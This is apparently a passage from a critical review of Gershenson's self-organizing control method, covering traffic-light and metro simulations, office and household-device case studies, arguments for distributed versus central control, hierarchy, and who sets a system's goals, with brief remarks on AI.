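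The coordinated plan did better with pedestrians than without them, because longer greens on the side streets gave platoons time to arrive. So part of the self-organizing lights' gain in the first row may come from comparing them with a weak plan. Their delay of 32.8 is 38 percent below the plan's 53.1, but only about 20 percent below the 40.9 the plan achieved with longer greens.

Day and Bullock tested a variant of Gershenson's rule that compared the numbers of cars approaching on the two streets at each moment, instead of adding them up over time. They also set a maximum green time so that no one could wait forever. *Sotl-platoon* has no such limit, so a steady trickle of single cars could count as one long tail and hold the green indefinitely, however many cars were waiting at the red light.

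In 2019 Gershenson still based his case for the lights on simulations, which by then had up to ten thousand crossings, and noted that no benchmarks existed for comparing methods. Movius and van Vuuren (2019), in *A Case for Implementing Self-Organising Traffic Signal Control on South African Roads*, were still arguing for putting such lights into use.

A related method by Lämmer and Helbing gives green to the street where it is expected to serve the most cars for the time required, but overrides this rule when another street has waited too long. Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026), in *Slower but Faster*, mention successful implementations of variants of this method. Their own study simulates a regular grid of 16 crossings and an irregular version of it. They ran each condition ten times, with demand rising and falling every ten minutes, and included the time cars spent waiting to enter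 the network.

They tested two kinds of self-organizing lights, neither of them Gershenson's. On the regular grid, the self-organizing lights beat ordinary sensor-controlled lights at low and medium demand but only matched them at the highest demand. Roundabouts did better than any lights, cutting delays by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 compared with the best self-organizing ones. With a speed limit of about 40 km/h, roundabouts also gave the same average speed as sensor-controlled lights with a limit of 50 km/h.

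In Gershenson's terms, a roundabout is also a mediator. Its only rule is that entering cars give way, and it needs no sensors or program. In the thesis, he had recommended roundabouts for neighbourhoods with slow and light traffic, but on this regular grid they also worked best at three times the base demand.

On the irregular network, roundabouts at every crossing worked well until average demand reached about 3.1 times the base level, and then traffic broke down. At the highest demand setting, with surges, only 29 to 65 percent of cars completed their trips. The self-organizing lights kept traffic moving under these conditions and had the lowest delays. Dailisan and colleagues simulated no pedestrians, so their results do not resolve the problem that Day and Bullock found.

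### Trains and platforms

*Self-Organization Leads to Supraoptimal Performance in Public Transportation Systems* (Gershenson, 2011) also applies local control to public transport, where equal intervals between vehicles are hard to maintain. Each station has a counter that rises until a vehicle leaves and then returns to zero. A vehicle departs if nobody is waiting, or when the counter exceeds the distance to the vehicle behind it plus a margin for passengers still waiting to board.

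Gershenson simulated five vehicles and five stations, with a hundred runs for each method and level of demand. Faster trips more than made up for the longer waits on the platform, a result he calls "supraoptimal" because, under the usual theory, equal intervals are best.

Carreón, Gershenson and Pineda (2017), in *Improving public transportation systems with self-organization*, adapted the method to Line 1 of the Mexico City metro, using real distances, speeds and passenger numbers. In their simulation, the method kept trains about 1.9 minutes apart and restored regular intervals after disruptions, so it outperformed their model of the metro's existing regulation. They did not test it on real trains.

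When the platform signs were tried out at Balderas station, measurements showed that trains spent less time at the platform. This is the clearest real-world support for Gershenson's idea of a mediator. But the signs stay the same however many passengers there are, and Gershenson classes them as passive control. Their success therefore does not show that the kind of adaptive control he proposed for traffic lights would work on a street.

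### Offices and household devices

The thesis's other two case studies have much less evidence behind them. For government offices, Gershenson built an abstract model called a random agent network. To finish its task, each agent needs answers from other agents chosen at random. Requests queue up, and each answer takes one time step. To improve the network, the program finds the agent with the longest queue. Among the agents that depend on it, the one with the longest delay then sends its requests to the agent with the shortest queue instead.

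Gershenson tested this rule on a thousand networks of 15 agents for each type of network, and on networks of 100 agents. When agents depended on only a few others, a handful of changes brought most random networks close to their best output. The model leaves out the cost of reorganizing and assumes that any agent can answer any request, so a legal question could go to any free clerk. The rule also requires someone to compare all the queues in the organization, whereas a traffic light needs information only about its own crossing. The chapter's proposals for real offices, such as shortcuts in the hierarchy and forms tailored to each applicant, remained untested.

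The chapter on household devices contains only concepts. Gershenson imagines a kitchen assistant that compares a recipe with the food in the house and orders whatever is missing. Devices would have to learn how to communicate, which other devices to cooperate with, and how to divide tasks. He ran no simulations because he thought they would only repeat results that de Jong had obtained in 2000 in a slightly different context.

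## Why control should be distributed, and when it should not be

In the thesis, Gershenson gives four reasons for spreading control among the parts of a system instead of leaving it to a central controller:

- A central solution may be out of date when it arrives, like the week-long computation for a problem that changes every day.
- Even a computer that could solve the problem in real time would have to wait for data from the whole system, and sending and combining the data takes time.
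- If a central controller fails, the whole system stops. If one part of a distributed controller fails, the others can carry on.
- Nobody can fully predict a complex system from a model of it, so any plan made in advance will miss some situations.

Gershenson concludes that a designer can steer a self-organizing system but not strictly control it, and he compares such systems to teenagers. Because teenagers have their own goals, others cannot control them tightly and can only try to keep certain variables within bounds so that the teenagers do not "break", a word he takes from Ashby. A designer steers traffic in a similar way, by setting a threshold and a minimum green time and letting the arriving cars determine when each light changes. The comparison is limited because a teenager may reject the bounds, whereas a traffic light has only the goals that an observer ascribes to it.

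### How well the reasons hold up

Faster computers weaken the argument about outdated solutions. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the week's computation in ten minutes, which is soon enough for a problem that changes daily but not for traffic at a crossing. Faster hardware also helps little with some problems. In his later paper on cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical processes, Gershenson notes that coordinating traffic lights is "EXP-complete", so the time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially as a city adds crossings. If each extra crossing doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more crossings in the same time.

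A city does not need the exact optimum, and Gershenson's traffic lights do not guarantee it, so it is fairer to compare their local rule with a central method that also approximates. Established adaptive systems, such as those in Sydney and Singapore, already adjust their timing to recent average demand. Gershenson considers this usually better than no adaptation, but wants lights to respond to the demand in each cycle.

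Electronic communication has also made data available sooner. Gershenson writes approvingly of Cybersyn, a Chilean government project of the early 1970s. Factories reported their output and needs every day by telex, and people in a central room decided which needs were most urgent. According to Gershenson, this kept the country supplied despite widespread strikes, until the military coup of 1973 ended the project. Daily reports were apparently recent enough for distributing goods, so central control can work well if information arrives faster than the situation changes.

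Distributed control also has delays. Gershenson's lights exchange no messages, so information about traffic travels only as fast as the cars, and a car at 50 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 250 metres. That is fast enough to switch the next light. But a crossing ten blocks from a stadium cannot prepare for the crowd leaving a match, whereas a central office could know when the match ends.

The damage from a failed centre depends on the design. Engineers can give a central computer a backup, or let each traffic light return to a fixed programme when it loses its connection. Distributed systems can also fail as a whole. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which discusses AI for complex systems, cites work by Perrow and Leveson on high-risk technologies. They found that failures often come from tight coupling, complex interactions and poor organization rather than from one faulty component.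 Distributing control does not remove these causes. Gershenson points out that the Internet's network structure withstands random failures but is fragile under directed attack. A few elements in this type of network have very many links, so the network can depend heavily on them even without an official centre.

Unpredictability is a good reason to use feedback, but a weaker reason to distribute control. Gershenson's own example is a central bank, a single institution that can restrain an overheating economy without knowing the causes. Designers of local rules cannot fully predict the results either. *Sotl-request*, his early rule for traffic lights, failed in dense traffic, and his flocking rules slowed cars on a simulated freeway.

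In *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, Gershenson (2024) accepts that unpredictability may be less of a challenge in practice than in theory, because someone interested in one context may be able to explore all or many of its possibilities and then predict what the system will do. He adds that this knowledge may become obsolete if the problem changes.

The case for distributed control is strongest where conditions change quickly and the information needed for a decision is available locally, as when switching a traffic light. It is weaker for decisions such as where to build a bridge.

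### The place of hierarchy

The thesis's notion of self-organization excludes functions "determined hierarchically", but its chapter on government offices allows some hierarchy. Gershenson argues that when a task is too complex for individual agents, they have to form groups and coordinate, and some end up telling others what to do. Even in a highly distributed organization, some members will have more influence than others. He wants the hierarchy to change with the task, so that one department may rank above another in logistics and below it in legal matters. Those at the top can also delegate some control, which reduces the information that has to travel up and down the hierarchy.

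Gershenson illustrates the benefit of an intermediate level with the European Union, which he describes as having 25 members. If every member has to listen to the others before a decision, a single meeting takes 25 "decision delays", one for each member. If the members first meet in five groups of five, all at the same time, the group meetings take five delays. The five groups then need another five to reach a joint decision, so the total is ten.

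Gershenson warns that too many groups would also cause delays. By the same arithmetic, twelve groups of two or three members would need three delays for the first round and twelve for the second, or 15 in all. Five groups is the best number for two rounds.

The saving depends on members accepting what their groups agree in the second round. If every group had to discuss the result again, the total would rise from 10 to 15. Members also hear less of one another's arguments, so two countries in different groups might miss a compromise they would have found in a full meeting.

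### Who sets the goal

Control in Gershenson's method is only partly distributed, because the designer's purpose determines the system's goals. A designer may impose mediators from above, and some mediators remove elements or force them to change. Government offices are a partial exception, because Gershenson says that the state, the public and the office itself can jointly determine what an office is for.

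*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines an entity as being in control if it can both set goals and achieve them. To achieve them, it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a wide enough range of responses. It may delegate some of this to its parts, since no entity can actively control every component all the time. By this definition, the designer of self-organizing traffic lights has delegated the sensing, deciding and switching to the lights but still sets the goal.

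The settings of the traffic rule also depend on goals, which the city has to choose because the lights cannot. Gershenson suggests giving priority vehicles extra weight when a light counts the waiting traffic. With the threshold from his grid experiments, a bus with a weight of ten would wait five time steps at a red light, while a single car would wait 41. He would count a pedestrian who presses the button as one approaching car, and accept only one press per cycle to prevent misuse. A city that wanted to encourage walking could give pedestrians more weight.

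Gershenson calls traffic lights that respond to traffic "democratic" and fixed ones "autocratic". Drivers influence when the responsive lights change, but they don't decide whom the lights count or how much weight each person gets. "Democratic" therefore describes where the lights get their information better than it describes who has power over them.

### Testing before understanding

Gershenson asks designers to balance ability against clarity. A powerful system can solve many complex problems, but it is of little use if nobody understands how it works, because designers need to understand a system to control it. However, he also says that designers need not understand a solution before testing it, and often understand it only afterwards. He compares the designer to a teacher. A teacher who tells students exactly what to do limits them to what the teacher knows, and creativity needs more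 freedom. Similarly, he writes, self-organizing lights can find solutions "without the need of the designer even understanding the solution".

These statements are compatible if the designer understands the rule but not yet its overall effects. Each traffic light follows a short, clear rule, but the pattern that many lights and cars produce together is hard to work out in advance. Because the rule was clear, Gershenson could correct it once he had seen the pattern. If nobody could understand the rule, a bad result would be much less help in correcting it.

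Gershenson recommends simulations and a pilot study as safeguards, with random disturbances added to the simulation so that the system has to deal with unexpected situations. In offices, he suggests introducing changes gradually alongside the old procedures, so that the office can go back to them. However, tests cover only the conditions someone has included. A simulation without pedestrians cannot reveal a problem with pedestrians, but a designer who understands why short cycles help might suspect one.

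In the later paper, Gershenson argues that engineers want to be certain their systems will never fail, but that the systems will fail anyway. He considers formal proofs limited because they assume idealized conditions, so "We just have to try and see". This undervalues proofs. Even if nobody can predict traffic across a whole city, an engineer can prove that a control program never gives green to two crossing streets at once. If the equipment works, that guarantee holds whatever the traffic does. It also fits the idea of steering, because it sets a firm limit and lets the lights adapt within it.

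### Choosing a kind of control

Gershenson considers his method redundant for problems that are static or well understood. In the last chapter of the thesis, he calls the method's generality both its main virtue and its main limitation. It applies to any domain, but designers have to do more work to fit it to a particular problem, and specialized methods should be more efficient where they exist. He therefore offers it as a starting point for domains that have no methods of their own.

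The chapter lists other limitations. Nobody had put any of the three case studies into practice, although Gershenson thought a pilot with a few traffic lights in Brussels might begin that year. He had covered too many domains to go deeply into any of them. The method also needed more formal work before people could apply it widely. For example, he had a formula for comparing the complexity of two systems but none for comparing how organized they are.

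The later paper gives criteria for choosing between three kinds of control. The table combines Gershenson's criteria with the drawbacks he mentions.

| Control | Direction of influence | Complexity | Elements or local problems | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | From the top down | Low | Alike or different | The controller must become more complex as the system does |
| Distributed | From the bottom up | High | Alike | Local solutions may be hard to combine |
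| Self-organizing | Both ways | High | Alike or different | It may be harder to design and test |

Under distributed control, each part has limited information about the rest, so its solution assumes that the other parts face similar problems. Gershenson writes in one sentence that distributed control works only for "heterogeneous" systems, but this contradicts his table and his explanation, so it is probably a slip. In a self-organizing system, the parts also change the system, which in turn regulates the parts, as with traffic lights and platoons.

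In the thesis, Gershenson mainly contrasted central control with control that was both distributed and self-organizing. In the later paper, he treats central, distributed and self-organizing control as three options, none of which is best for every problem. He also specifies speed more precisely, with a requirement he calls "requisite temporal variety": a controller that responds to changes should adapt as fast as the thing it controls. He now accepts some passive mediators, such as the signs on metro platforms, although he wrote in the thesis that a static control could not cope with a complex system.

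The criteria are only a rough guide, because Gershenson does not say where low complexity ends and high complexity begins, or test the table against a range of systems. In principle, self-organizing control can handle everything that distributed control can, so the choice between them depends on how much extra design and testing an engineer can do. The table also leaves out how serious a failure would be. It may be acceptable to mistime a few green lights while learning what works, but the same approach would be hard to defend in a chemical plant.

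### Adaptive technologies and AI

The thesis discusses steering adaptive technologies in most detail in its chapter on household devices. Gershenson proposes that each device should learn which others to trust. It would make more requests to devices that had helped it and fewer to those that had refused. He expects that fraudsters or spies might program some devices to try to manipulate others.

People would still guide the network. A global community of users and developers would supply the default rules, and devices would prompt their owner when they could not interpret a message. The owner would rate the overall result, for instance from one to ten, and the devices would reinforce whatever had led to good ratings. But a single rating would not show which of several devices had caused a poor result, so it might take many ratings to identify the cause.

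In the thesis, Gershenson also favours automating routine decisions to reduce delays in government offices. He cites banks that use computers to decide on credit, and suggests similar methods for judging visa applicants and prospective students. He was more cautious in a talk on AI in Mexico City in May 2018. According to Gamiño González (2018), in *El ser humano, ¿reemplazado por una máquina?*, he said that people expect better decisions from algorithms because machines can process so much data, but that relying on them also makes decisions less diverse.

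Gershenson argues that less diverse systems are easier to control but adapt less well to sudden changes. By the same reasoning, if every bank used the same model to judge credit, one error could affect all of them at once.

In the talk, Gershenson also argued that machines were far from replacing people because each was built for one domain, so a self-driving car could not ride a motorcycle. Language models that handle many kinds of task have since weakened that argument. He saw machines as complementing people, and Gamiño González quotes him as optimistic about the "simbiosis" (symbiosis) developing between them.

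Gershenson's work on traffic comes closest to applying mediators to autonomous machines. In his thesis, he thought that self-driving cars might one day make traffic lights obsolete. In a later paper, he reports that self-organizing lights would improve traffic more than making every car autonomous and keeping traditional lights, and that combining self-organizing lights with autonomous cars would work better still. This suggests that more capable agents may still need a good mediator.

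Gershenson's more recent writing on AI is mostly about what intelligence is and how far anyone can predict it. *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) compares brains, swarms and computers by their organization rather than their material. In 2024, he wrote that interactions in AI systems can produce new information, which limits prediction. He also questioned whether machines really understand, because people can change meanings freely and adaptively, and formal systems seem to limit this ability in AI. He added that researchers still had no general framework for describing, understanding and controlling complex systems, and that research on AI or artificial life might produce one. He did not present the method from his 2007 thesis as that framework.

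In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, a history of AI that Gershenson co-wrote, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that the human contribution does not shrink as systems learn more but "relocates", mostly to places that "our instruments do not record". They also think benchmark results cannot settle whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only in budget. The idea that the human contribution moves elsewhere fits the thesis's view of steering, in which designers stop dictating behaviour but still choose goals and limits. That connection is an inference, and the history is not known to make it.

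*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), by other researchers, treats AI systems as complex systems and proposes principles for policymakers. Gershenson does not appear to have applied his five steps to any current AI system. To do so, he would have to decide which agents make up the system and whose satisfaction counts, and then test whether a proposed mediator reduces the harm the agents do to one another.
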